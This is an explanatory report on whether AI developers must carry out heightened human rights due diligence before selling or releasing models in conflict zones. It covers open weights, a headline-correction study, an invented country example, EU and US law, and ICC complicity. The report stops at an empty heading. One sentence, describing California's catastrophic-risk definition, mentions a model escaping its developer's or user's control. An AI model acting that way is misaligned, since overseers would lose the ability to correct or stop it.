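With hosted access, the developer can run automatic checks for misuse, but a request often gives little indication of its purpose. An aid worker and an interrogator might both ask for a translation of the same message. Reading more of what users write would help the developer understand their purpose, but it would also reduce their privacy. If a developer knows it won't be able to tell harmless from harmful use later, it needs to rely more on what it can learn about the customer beforehand.

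AI agents make it harder to know when to repeat due diligence. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. A city government might buy one to answer letters from residents. A year later, an official could connect it to police files and tell it to list everyone who has complained about the army. The risk would then be very different, even though there had been none of the usual occasions for repeating due diligence, such as a new market, product or contract.

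The OECD partly anticipates this. It warns that two AI systems that are harmless separately can become dangerous when they interact, and it advises companies to review their findings after significant changes. A developer could apply that advice by defining a significant change as a change in what the agent can access. High-risk customers would have to ask before connecting an agent to police, border or phone records, and the developer would review the request as if it were a new sale. This could work for hosted agents under contract, but customers who run the model on their own machines could ignore the rule.

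### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the later steps in the procedure, because the developer can no longer cut off a customer who misuses the model or withdraw it from a country. The developer can put conditions in the licence, but the OECD warns that these may be difficult to enforce when anyone can download the system. A licence is unlikely to deter an interior ministry that wants to spy on dissidents. The developer is left with the assessment before release, and it can't take the weights back if that assessment turns out to be wrong.

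A developer can be responsible for harm caused by strangers who download its model. It might argue otherwise because, under the UN Guiding Principles, a company can be directly linked to harm through a business relationship, and someone who downloads a free file may not have one with the developer. But a company can also contribute to harm by making it easier for someone else to cause it, and the OECD expressly covers the distribution of open-source software. The contribution has to be substantial, and the developer would have a strong defence if nobody could have foreseen the misuse. That defence would be weaker if journalists had reported, before the model was published, that a government was looking for exactly such a tool.

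The best argument for open weights in a conflict is that nobody can switch them off. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost both models within days of the first one's launch. A hospital in a war zone that ran an open model on its own computers would have kept it. Its doctors' questions would also have stayed on those computers, where a government couldn't get them by demanding records from a foreign company. Local programmers can also adapt open weights to languages that the developer neglected, as Facebook neglected Burmese.

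An army gets the same advantages, including privacy. Which effect is larger depends on what the new model adds to the models people can already download. Publishing it gives the army little if an older open model already sorts messages well in the local language, but otherwise it may give the army something it could not get elsewhere. Here a developer can compare its model with the best published alternatives on the same task to test the claim that a rival would supply the customer anyway.

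### Measuring the risk before release

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns the UN Guiding Principles into a three-stage method meant to measure human rights risks directly in what a model writes. An evaluator first chooses a task in a particular setting where the model could affect people's rights. The evaluator then designs measures of how bad the possible harm is, how many people it reaches and how likely it is. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results for each right and considers whether anyone could undo the harm. The researchers left reversibility out of the measurements because it depends on who is using the model.

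They tested the method on news headlines. In a September 2024 debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They collected articles from 14 news organizations and had five models write headlines for them using 12 versions of the instructions. They then checked whether each headline corrected the claim and whether it leaned further left or right than the original.

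Across all the models, 53.3 per cent of headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2 per cent cast doubt on it indirectly and 18.5 per cent did neither. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest failure rate, at 13.8 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick the highest, at 24.8 per cent. But a newsroom that looked only at accuracy would have missed that when Claude failed to correct the claim, it mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity 72.8 per cent of the time, more than any other model.

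The results do not settle how serious the risk is. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to readers' freedom of thought as high, yet the models significantly strengthened a headline's political slant in only 3 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. The researchers also gave weight to the extra references to ethnicity, which is reasonable, but another team could have rated the same results "medium". The automatic labels for corrections and other features of the headlines matched human judgement about 79 per cent of the time.

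The study covers one American story in English, and newer models have replaced all five it tested. Raman and colleagues say their measures may not transfer to other settings. For release decisions in conflict areas, the method is more useful than the scores. Before launching in a country close to war, a developer could collect the rumours that each side spreads about the other and test whether its model corrects them in the local languages. This would take days or weeks, but it would not show how an interior ministry might use a model that works perfectly.

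### An invented example

Karsovia is an imaginary country close to civil war. The government has passed emergency laws, militias are recruiting, and radio stations call the northern minority traitors. An AI developer is considering three ways to offer its new model there. It could launch a free app, which it expects two million people to use. The interior ministry wants a contract for software to "sort correspondence". The developer also plans to publish the model's weights worldwide. No open model yet handles Karsovian well.

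The developer's staff identify two possible harms. The app might give everyone the wrong opening hours for government offices, wasting half an hour of each user's time. The ministry might use the model to search intercepted messages, then detain 300 dissidents.

| | Wrong opening hours | Detentions |
|---|---|---|
| People affected if it happens | 2,000,000 | 300 |
| Probability | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
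| Expected number of people | 100,000 | 30 |
| Gravity | Half an hour lost | Prison and possibly torture |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly | No |

A developer that ranked risks by the expected number of people affected would start with the opening hours, whereas ranking by severity would put the detentions first, because they are far graver and a prisoner cannot get the lost months back.

A calculation that also counts how much each person suffers may give the same answer. The expected number of people affected is about 3,333 times as large for the opening hours as for the detentions, so the detentions come first if one detention is more than 3,333 times as bad as losing half an hour. If the developer counted only hours lost, a detention would have to last more than about ten weeks to meet that threshold. Counting fear, torture and the effect on other critics would make the required detention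 much shorter.

The ranking becomes less clear as the detentions become less likely. If their chance were one in a million, few people would want the developer to spend most of its effort preventing them. The OECD tells companies to consider both severity and likelihood but gives no formula for combining them, so the developer would have to use its judgement. It should also correct the opening hours, which might take an afternoon, since the ranking matters only when it cannot do both.

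The developer should refuse the ministry contract. In this example, the ministry jailed journalists before the last election, and the correspondence it wants to sort includes messages its agents have intercepted. It would run the model on a closed network that the developer could not monitor. A ban on political surveillance would offer little protection, because Karsovia's judges do not rule against the ministry. If detentions followed, the developer would probably have contributed to them, as the supplier did in the OECD's union example.

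The ministry could reply that it needs the software to stop the militias, and that a civil war would kill far more than 300 people. The developer must take this argument seriously even though the ministry also has bad motives. It could offer to help with a task that does not identify people, such as translating public safety warnings. It could reconsider the full contract if an independent court gained the power to review the ministry's searches.

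The developer should launch the app, but only after some preparation. Karsovians would get medical advice, translation and help with official forms when they may need them most, and withholding the app would do little to prevent the detentions. Before the launch, the developer should hire reviewers who speak Karsovian, consult people from both communities and test the model on rumours about the northern minority. It should also keep users' conversations outside the country, delete them quickly and employ nobody the police could threaten.

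Ministry officials could still open ordinary accounts, so the developer limits bulk processing and watches for attempts to evade the limit. It also decides in advance what it would do if war broke out. For example, it might keep the app running but block it from writing hundreds of versions of the same political message. If the developer later had to leave, it would warn users and give them time to save what they need.

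The developer should hold back the open weights for now. If it published them, the ministry could download the model that the developer had refused to sell it and run it without the app's limits. No other open model works well in Karsovian, so the release would give the ministry a new capability. Removing Karsovian from the published version might not help for long, since the ministry could itself train the model on Karsovian text.

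This decision has a serious drawback, because people in every other country lose the open model too. It may seem absurd for one interior ministry to determine what students in Brazil can download. The UN Guiding Principles do little to resolve this, because under them a company cannot offset harm in one place by doing good in another. Applying that rule strictly could block almost every open release of a capable model, since some government would misuse the model, but a loose reading would allow the developer to ignore the 300 dissidents.

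The developer can avoid part of the problem by asking how much difference its own release would make. If another company published a model that was just as good in Karsovian, the ministry would already have what it needed, and holding back the weights would protect almost nobody. The developer could then publish the weights and still refuse the contract.

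## Which laws and courts can hold an AI developer to it?

No law now in force clearly requires an AI developer to carry out heightened due diligence before releasing a model. The European Union's due diligence directive comes closest, but companies don't have to comply until July 2029, and it probably doesn't cover most of what customers do with a model. The EU's AI Act and the new state laws in California and New York mainly address other risks. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court closed the main route by which foreign victims had sued American companies for helping governments abuse them. Prosecutors can still charge executives with crimes, but they have to prove a lot about what the executives knew or wanted.

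Suppose the developer had sold the model to the Karsovian interior ministry, and the ministry had used it to find and detain 300 dissidents. Some laws could have required the developer to check the ministry before the sale. Others could punish the developer or compensate the dissidents afterwards.

### The EU due diligence directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires very large companies to look for harm to people's rights and the environment, prevent it where they can and help remedy it where they caused it. Before any company had to comply, lawmakers cut the directive back through *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which cites a report that called the original rules "a major source of regulatory burden".

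| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | More than €450 million in turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
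| Victims' right to sue | An EU-wide rule | Whatever national law provides |
| Last resort with a harmful partner | End the relationship if the harm is severe | Suspend the relationship |
| Routine reassessment | At least every 12 months | At least every five years |

The directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by July 2028. A company has to meet the size test two years in a row before the duties apply.

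Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would easily qualify, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably would too. A non-EU company with €20 billion in worldwide sales is covered if more than €1.5 billion of that comes from the EU. Mistral, the best-known French developer, would not be covered until it had more than 5,000 employees. EU lawmakers left out the employee test for foreign companies because it would have been hard to apply to them, so an American company with 2,000 employees could be covered while a French rival with 4,000 was not.

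The test also favours developers that give away their model weights. They earn nothing from the downloads, so they could stay below the threshold however many people in Europe use their models. The test probably excludes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models.

### Does the directive cover what customers do?

The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries' operations, and those of business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes everyone who helps make the product, such as chip suppliers and firms that hire people to label training data. Downstream, it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The directive's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, say the chain excludes downstream partners related to a company's services (Council of the European Union, 2024).

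A ministry that buys access to a hosted model is a service customer, so its conduct falls outside the chain of activities the directive covers. The directive may therefore do more for the workers who label a model's training data than for the people a ministry tracks with the finished model. The directive also excludes the distribution of products that need an export licence once a government has approved the export, and this exception may cover the riskiest sales.

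Campaigners could still argue that the decision to sell is part of the developer's own operations, and the text gives them some support. Companies may have to change their "design and distribution practices" to prevent harm, and they must consult anyone whose rights their products and services could directly affect. According to the Council of the European Union's recitals, a company can also cause harm jointly with a business partner by substantially facilitating it.

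If every sale counted as the seller's own operation, as this argument implies, the limits on downstream partners would have almost no effect, and lawmakers clearly meant them to have one. A developer that sells the ministry its standard product would probably be outside the directive. The argument is stronger if the developer's engineers build a system for the ministry, as Microsoft's reportedly did for Unit 8200, because the company itself is doing that work. No regulator or court can settle the point until the directive applies.

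### How the directive treats conflict

The directive has no separate procedure for conflict. It requires companies to consider risk factors, including geography, and the European Commission to publish guidance by July 2027 on the risks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas. Under the 2024 recitals, companies should adapt their processes to such areas, in line with international humanitarian law, and the Commission's guidance should take into account UNDP's guide to heightened due diligence.

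Through that guidance, the UN procedure could influence how regulators judge companies. A regulator deciding whether a company had taken "appropriate measures" in a war zone could compare the company's work with the steps UNDP recommends. But guidance cannot add duties to the directive, which does not require a company to analyse its own effect on a war.

The 2026 changes to the directive also make some of the UN's advice harder to require. A company first reviews its operations broadly, "based solely on reasonably available information", which generally rules out questioning its business partners. It looks more closely only where that review finds severe and likely harm, but UN guidance calls for interviews on several sides of the conflict. The directive also no longer requires companies to consult the people affected when deciding whether to suspend a partner, so it requires less consultation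 than a responsible exit calls for.

An AI developer may release several generations of models in the five years between routine reviews. However, companies must reassess sooner after a significant change or when they have reason to expect new risks. The original recitals give entering a new region and making a new product as examples of significant changes, so a developer would find it hard to deny that launching a new model in a new country was one.

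The directive is stricter than the UN procedure in one respect, because the UN procedure has no rule for when a company must act against a partner. Under the directive, if other measures fail, a company must refuse new business with the partner and suspend the activity concerned, provided the contract's governing law allows it. The company can continue the relationship if suspension would foreseeably do manifestly worse harm, but it must be ready to justify this to the regulator. A developer could have good reason to use this exception to keep serving a hospital, but it could also use it as a pretext to keep serving a ministry, so much would depend on how closely regulators examined its reasons.

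The directive never requires business partners, including armies and intelligence agencies, to disclose classified information or anything that would put a state's essential security interests at risk. If a defence ministry refused to say what it was storing, the supplier could record the refusal and would not automatically be at fault. The directive does not require the supplier to treat the refusal as a reason to decline the contract.

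### Orders, fines and compensation

Each EU country must appoint an independent regulator with the power to demand information, investigate, impose fines and order a company to stop a breach. The regulator can also take interim measures if severe and irreparable harm is imminent. These powers are much stronger than a national contact point's.

Anyone, inside or outside the EU, can submit a "substantiated concern" to a regulator and ask it to protect their identity. A lawyer for the Karsovian dissidents could therefore submit one. The regulator would have to assess it and give reasons for its decision.

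For a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But a company can avoid a fine even when serious harm occurs, because the European Union's revised text requires appropriate measures rather than success in preventing harm. A company complies if it searches properly but misses a harm, or if it leaves a harm until it has dealt with worse ones.

Compensation is less certain because lawmakers removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so each country decides when victims can sue. If a national court holds a company liable, the victims have a right to full compensation but not to punitive damages. Lawmakers also dropped the requirement that national liability rules apply even when foreign law would normally govern the case. European courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage happened, so a Karsovian dissident suing in Paris or Berlin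 might have to rely on Karsovian law unless France or Germany chooses to make its own liability rules override it.

### France's duty of vigilance

France has had a general due diligence law since 2017. It requires companies based in France to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" if they employ at least 5,000 people in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. The plan must map the risks of serious harm to people and the environment, assess subsidiaries and suppliers, set out preventive measures, provide a way to report risks, and track the results.

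Under the French law, a campaign group or trade union can give a company formal notice that its plan is inadequate. If the company has not complied after three months, the group or union can ask a court to order improvements, with a daily penalty if the company still does not comply. Victims can also sue for damages, but they have to prove that the breach caused their loss. The Constitutional Council struck out the law's separate fines before it took effect, because the duties were too vague to support a punishment.

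In December 2023 a Paris court gave its first full judgment under the law, against the postal company La Poste. The court found the company's risk map too general to show which risks to address first. It ordered a better one but did not impose a daily penalty. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. The case shows that judges can assess the quality of due diligence, although it did not involve war. No court had to make that assessment in the Lafarge or Ericsson cases.

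France's duty of vigilance law does not apply to the main AI developers. Mistral is too small, and American parent companies are not based in France, though a large enough French subsidiary would need its own plan. It is also unclear whether the law covers harm caused by a company's customers. It mentions only subcontractors and suppliers, but it also covers harm from the company's own activities. Campaigners used that provision in 2023 to sue the bank BNP Paribas over its financing of oil and gas companies. If a bank is responsible for harm caused by clients it lends to, a developer might be responsible for harm caused by customers it sells to.

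France will have to fit its law to the EU directive by 2028. The revised directive lets governments narrow existing national laws to match it, but does not require them to narrow who is covered. Governments may also keep or pass stricter rules for "specific products, services or situations". A law on selling surveillance tools to security forces in conflict areas would probably qualify. A due diligence law for the entire AI industry might not, because the recitals to the 2026 revision permit rules for "specific sectors of activity" but exclude rules for due diligence "in an entire sector".

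### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product on the European market. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk".

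The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. But the harm must come from the most advanced capabilities, spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, so the detention of 300 people in Karsovia would not qualify.

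Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed. The code requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could use that step to study how a model might affect a conflict, but it could also reasonably conclude that the Act requires it to consider only effects in Europe.

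The Act requires some users of high-risk systems, but not the developers, to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments. These users are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A German welfare office using AI to decide who gets benefits would need to carry out an assessment, but the developer of the underlying model would not. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

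The Act does not cover systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. It therefore still covers a general-purpose model sold to the public in Europe even if an army also uses it, but not a targeting system built on that model for the army.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers any regulator has over release decisions by frontier developers. But these powers exist to protect people in the EU, and the Commission could not use them solely because a developer had sold a model to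 an abusive government elsewhere.

### Export controls and data protection

Under a 2021 EU export control regulation, governments deciding whether to allow exports of surveillance technology should consider whether the foreign buyer might use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If an exporter finds through its own due diligence that a surveillance product not on the EU's control list is intended for such use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence.

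Here due diligence has a legal consequence before any sale. But the definition covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A general-purpose model that can sort intercepted messages would usually fall outside it, while a version adapted for an intelligence service might be covered. An exporter that never investigates also has less to report, so less careful companies have an advantage.

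Data protection law might have applied to the recordings in the Netherlands. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the work of a company's European establishments regardless of where the people in the data live. A cloud company that handles data for a customer has its own duties, such as warning the customer if it believes an instruction breaks the Regulation. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. However, the Regulation protects personal data and does not regulate a service's effects on a war, and a developer could avoid much of it by handling the data outside Europe.

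### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely resembles California's law, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

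These laws cover few human rights harms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Karsovian ministry's use of the model would meet none of these conditions, because officers would use it to make a list and then carry out the arrests themselves. The law also excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, including much of what the American military might do with a model.

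A developer can, however, be fined for breaking its own published framework. If it chose to include conflict analysis in that framework, California could arguably enforce that commitment. This would make the commitment more credible, but it also gives developers who are worried about fines a reason to promise less.

### Cisco v. Doe

In the 1990s and 2000s, foreign victims of abuse often sued companies in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in federal court for violations of international law. The U.S. Supreme Court nearly ended these suits on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, a case about a technology company's work for a repressive government.

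The plaintiffs are members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999, and relatives of members. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system to find believers but lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco, an American network equipment maker, won contracts to design the system, known as the Golden Shield. According to the plaintiffs, engineers in California built tools that recognized patterns in Falun Gong members' internet use, and Cisco promised in its Chinese marketing material to serve the campaign against them. Officials allegedly then used the information to arrest and torture thousands of people. No court tested these claims at trial, and judges had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

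If the plaintiffs are right, the customer told Cisco what it wanted, so Cisco did not need a conflict analysis to find out. Their claims describe a much stronger case than most victims of misused AI could bring, because a general-purpose developer rarely designs a product around the persecution of one group.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. First, deciding whether an American company helped a foreign government commit atrocities requires a court to judge that government, which can damage foreign relations. Second, the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide who can sue. In 2004 the Court had left open a narrow set of cases in which judges might create such a right, but Barrett concluded that there are no such cases.

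One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that the Act does not cover a person who only aids or abets the torturer. Eight justices agreed with that result, though Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan rejected part of the majority's reasoning, objecting to any rule that Congress must use the exact words "aiding and abetting".

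Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from both holdings, and Justices Kagan and Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute. She accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it and called the judgment "yet another low point in this Court's esteem for its precedents". She argued everyone accepted that Cisco's alleged conduct would violate universally recognized rules of international law.

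The majority's concern about foreign relations is serious, since a trial would have required an American court to rule on torture by China's security services. But prosecutors raise the same problem when they bring terrorism cases against companies. The Court had never itself created a new claim under the statute, but it acknowledged in a footnote that many plaintiffs had won large settlements, so the practical loss is larger than its record suggests. The risk of a trial gave companies a reason to settle, and perhaps to be careful, and that risk is now mostly gone.

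### What is left in American courts

The U.S. Supreme Court left in place three kinds of claim that judges recognized in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. None is likely to help a victim of AI surveillance. The torture statute still applies to someone who orders torture, but only if that person is an individual acting with a foreign government's authority, a condition that an executive who sells software to a ministry would rarely meet.

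Victims can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence or wrongful death, under state or foreign law. Villagers from Aceh in Indonesia sued ExxonMobil this way in 2001 over abuses by soldiers guarding its gas plant, and the company settled in 2023, shortly before trial. Few dissidents could keep a case going for 22 years, and a court may decline to hear a foreign claim in favor of courts in the country where the harm happened.

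Terrorism is different because Congress has expressly allowed American victims to sue those who knowingly give substantial help to an attack by a designated terrorist organization. But in 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided Islamic State by letting its supporters use their platforms. The companies had treated the group like any other user. A developer whose chatbot helps an unknown militant would have a similar defence, but a developer that signed a contract with such a group would not.

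American prosecutors can also bring charges, as they did against Lafarge for helping a terrorist organization. But American law has no equivalent crime for helping an abusive government that the United States has not sanctioned.

### Could executives be complicit in war crimes?

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court can try individuals but not companies, so a developer's executives and engineers could face charges. It has jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of a member state, even if the accused comes from elsewhere. An American executive could therefore face charges over an attack in Ukraine or the Palestinian territories, although the United States never joined.

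The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers how the treaty might apply to companies that provide AI targeting systems. Two parts of Article 25 matter most.

The first covers anyone who aids or abets a crime, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, ICC judges read this phrase to mean that helpers must intend their assistance to make the crime easier, but need only know that the crime itself will occur in the ordinary course of events. It would not be enough to prove that a supplier wanted to earn money and knew that civilians might die.

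The second concerns anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose. A contributor who knew the group intended to commit the crime can be convicted even without wanting to help. The court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis in 2014, partly for arranging the supply of weapons before a massacre.

Suppose a company sells an army software that ranks possible targets. If the sale happens in peacetime and the army later bombs a village, the executives had no relevant knowledge or purpose when they made the sale. If the executives keep updating the software after reliable investigators report that officers are using it to attack civilians deliberately, they may know enough to meet the knowledge test. Prosecutors would still have to show that the officers shared a criminal purpose, which is harder with a national army that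 also fights lawfully than with a militia that exists to attack a particular people. If the executives agreed to adjust the software to select more civilians, they would probably meet the purpose test as well.

AI also makes complicity harder to establish. A person can be complicit only if somebody commits a crime, and most war crimes require intent. If software wrongly labels a family as fighters and soldiers kill them, honestly believing the label, the soldiers may not have committed a war crime. In that case the supplier has not assisted one, even if better testing would have found the defect that led to the deaths.

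A supplier that updates its product during a war keeps learning about that war, which makes it harder to claim ignorance. Careful due diligence would add to that knowledge, and prosecutors could use it, as they did in the Lundin trial. ICC judges have generally held that awareness of a risk is not enough for criminal liability, whereas Swedish prosecutors can rely on indifference to a risk, so avoiding knowledge protects an executive somewhat more at the ICC than in Sweden.

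This gives suppliers a bad incentive, but not a decisive one, because a company that stops helping once it learns of crimes has a good defence. The ICC has never convicted a company executive, and it usually acts only when national courts do not. National prosecutors are the more realistic threat, especially in countries that can try war crimes committed abroad.

### Contact points, investors and public money

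Telenor's critics waited more than four years for a public finding from Norway's national contact point, and it brought no compensation. The prospects are worse for a complaint against an American developer. The US contact point is part of the State Department, which might have to handle a complaint about a developer that supplies the US military. The contact point also offers mediation without deciding whether a company followed the OECD Guidelines, so a complainant could not expect a finding like Norway's if the developer refused to take part.

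Investors can ask questions that the public cannot force a company to answer. The investors who wrote to Microsoft in 2025 about the misuse of AI held less than 0.0025% of the company, so they had no chance of winning a vote, and any influence they had came from publicity. In December 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a far larger shareholder, backed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, but shareholders voted it down. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control a majority of the votes and can defeat any shareholder proposal.

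Selling the shares is a stronger threat, but the largest technology companies make up so much of the market that big funds are reluctant to carry it out. The ethical rules of Norway's fund allow it to exclude companies that contribute to serious abuses in war. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's biggest technology companies. The fund had applied the same rules to smaller companies for years, so the obstacle was the size of the companies.

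Governments could also use their purchasing to encourage due diligence. The EU directive lets public bodies consider a company's due diligence when they award contracts, but does not require them to. A health service choosing between two developers' models could therefore favor the developer that had studied its effects on conflicts.

The largest known use of procurement against an AI developer, the US Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic, had the opposite aim. Developers can see that the US penalty is real, while the European preference is optional and modest.

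Lenders have similar powers. A bank can make a loan conditional on human rights checks, and many banks already do so for mines and dams under voluntary standards. The same standards can apply to building a data centre, but they cover matters such as land, water and construction workers, not which armies will use the computers.

| Route | Trigger | Enforcer | Sanction | Main gap for AI developers |
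|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | Very large company fails to take appropriate measures, from July 2029 | National regulators; courts where national law allows | Orders; fines up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; possible damages | Probably excludes most of what customers do |
| French duty of vigilance | Large company based in France has an inadequate plan | French courts, usually after a complaint by a union or campaign group | Orders, daily penalties, damages | No leading developer is both French and large enough |
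| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model breaks its duties | European Commission | Fines up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restrictions | Concerned with risks in the EU; excludes purely military systems |
| EU export controls | Export of surveillance technology that may serve repression | National licensing authorities | Refusal of a licence; national penalties | General-purpose models are rarely "specially designed" for surveillance |
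| EU data protection law | Unlawful handling of personal data by a European establishment | Data protection authorities and courts | Orders, damages, fines up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover | Does not consider effects on a conflict; handling data elsewhere avoids much of it |
| California and New York laws | Large developer fails to publish or follow its safety framework, or to report an incident | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Cover catastrophes, not ordinary repression |
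| US civil claims | Victim shows direct torture, an ordinary civil wrong or help for a terrorist attack | Federal and state courts | Damages | No general claim for helping a foreign government commit abuses |
| Rome Statute | Individual helps an international crime with the required purpose or knowledge | International Criminal Court | Prison, fines, forfeiture | Cannot try companies; honest mistakes caused by software may not be crimes |
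| National contact points | Complaint that a company ignored the OECD Guidelines | Government contact point | Published statement, at most criticism | Cannot order anything; the American office makes no findings on breaches |
| Investors | Concern about abuse or financial risk | Shareholders | Questions, votes, sale of shares | Founders control some companies, and others are too large for funds to sell easily |
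| Procurement and finance | Public body or lender sets human rights conditions | The buyer or lender | Loss of a contract or loan | Conditions are optional, and the US military has penalized a supplier's limits |

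## Should it become binding on AI developers, and in what form?

There is a good case for making heightened due diligence binding on AI developers that sell to armies, police forces or intelligence agencies involved in a conflict. The case is weaker for consumer apps, because a costly duty could push developers out of poor countries, whose people would lose a useful service. Even a duty limited to military and security sales has opponents. Some campaigners want companies to stop supplying AI for military targeting, while governments insist that such decisions belong to them.

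### A legal duty for technology companies

One of the most detailed proposals is in Human Rights Myanmar's *Impact of AI and the digital dictatorship on cultural life in Myanmar* (2025), a submission to a UN expert body. The group wants all governments to require heightened due diligence from technology companies that operate in conflict zones. The companies would have to publish yearly assessments of how their algorithms affect minorities and political dissent. The group also calls for independent auditors backed by the UN, a fund for victims of abuses involving AI, and sanctions on supplying Myanmar's army with facial recognition and predictive policing software.

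The group argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they police themselves. It says they have spent too little on safety staff for countries that matter little to their business, and have no incentive to explain how their systems work unless a law requires it. Facebook's shortage of Burmese speakers supports the point about staff.

Myanmar's government is unlikely to pass a helpful law. Its 2025 Cybersecurity Law makes companies store data inside the country, where the army can seize it. Human Rights Myanmar therefore wants binding rules from outside Myanmar, which in practice would have to come mainly from the countries where developers are based or earn their money. The group's audit proposal concerns social media platforms and which posts they promote, so it would need adapting for AI developers.

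The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has taken a similar view, urging governments to adopt mandatory due diligence for AI, along with oversight bodies and ethical rules for public purchasing, according to *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a document from the human rights organization GCHRAGD. The largest gap in the EU's due diligence directive concerns what happens to technology after a sale. Late in the negotiations, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked lawmakers to cover this in its statement *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology*, but they mostly left it out.

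### Voluntary standards and UNIDIR's framework

Supporters of voluntary guidance say that due diligence benefits the companies that do it. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) lists regulatory compliance, trust, competitiveness and resilience among the benefits of following the OECD's approach. If standards are compatible, a developer can also use one assessment in several countries. Voluntary guidance is easier to update than a law, which matters when products change every few months. These arguments do not rule out a later law, and the Global Compact does not argue against one.

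The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is writing a voluntary standard for companies that supply military AI, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. UNIDIR launched the project with the UN human rights office in February, at an international summit on military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). The framework is meant to give companies principles and practical guidelines, drawing on the UN Guiding Principles among other standards, and to help governments decide what to ask of suppliers.

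Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that governments need this framework because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. This is a strong reason to start due diligence early. By the time an army signs a contract, the developer has already chosen the training data and decided how to test the model, and a government reviewing the sale may be unable to change either.

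The framework will not be legally binding by itself. Companies that help write it, including Microsoft and Hitachi America, make no binding commitments and do not have to endorse the result. This may attract companies that would avoid treaty negotiations. But UNIDIR also lets contributors keep their names off the public list, so outsiders cannot know everyone who influenced the text.

### The June 2026 call to halt supply

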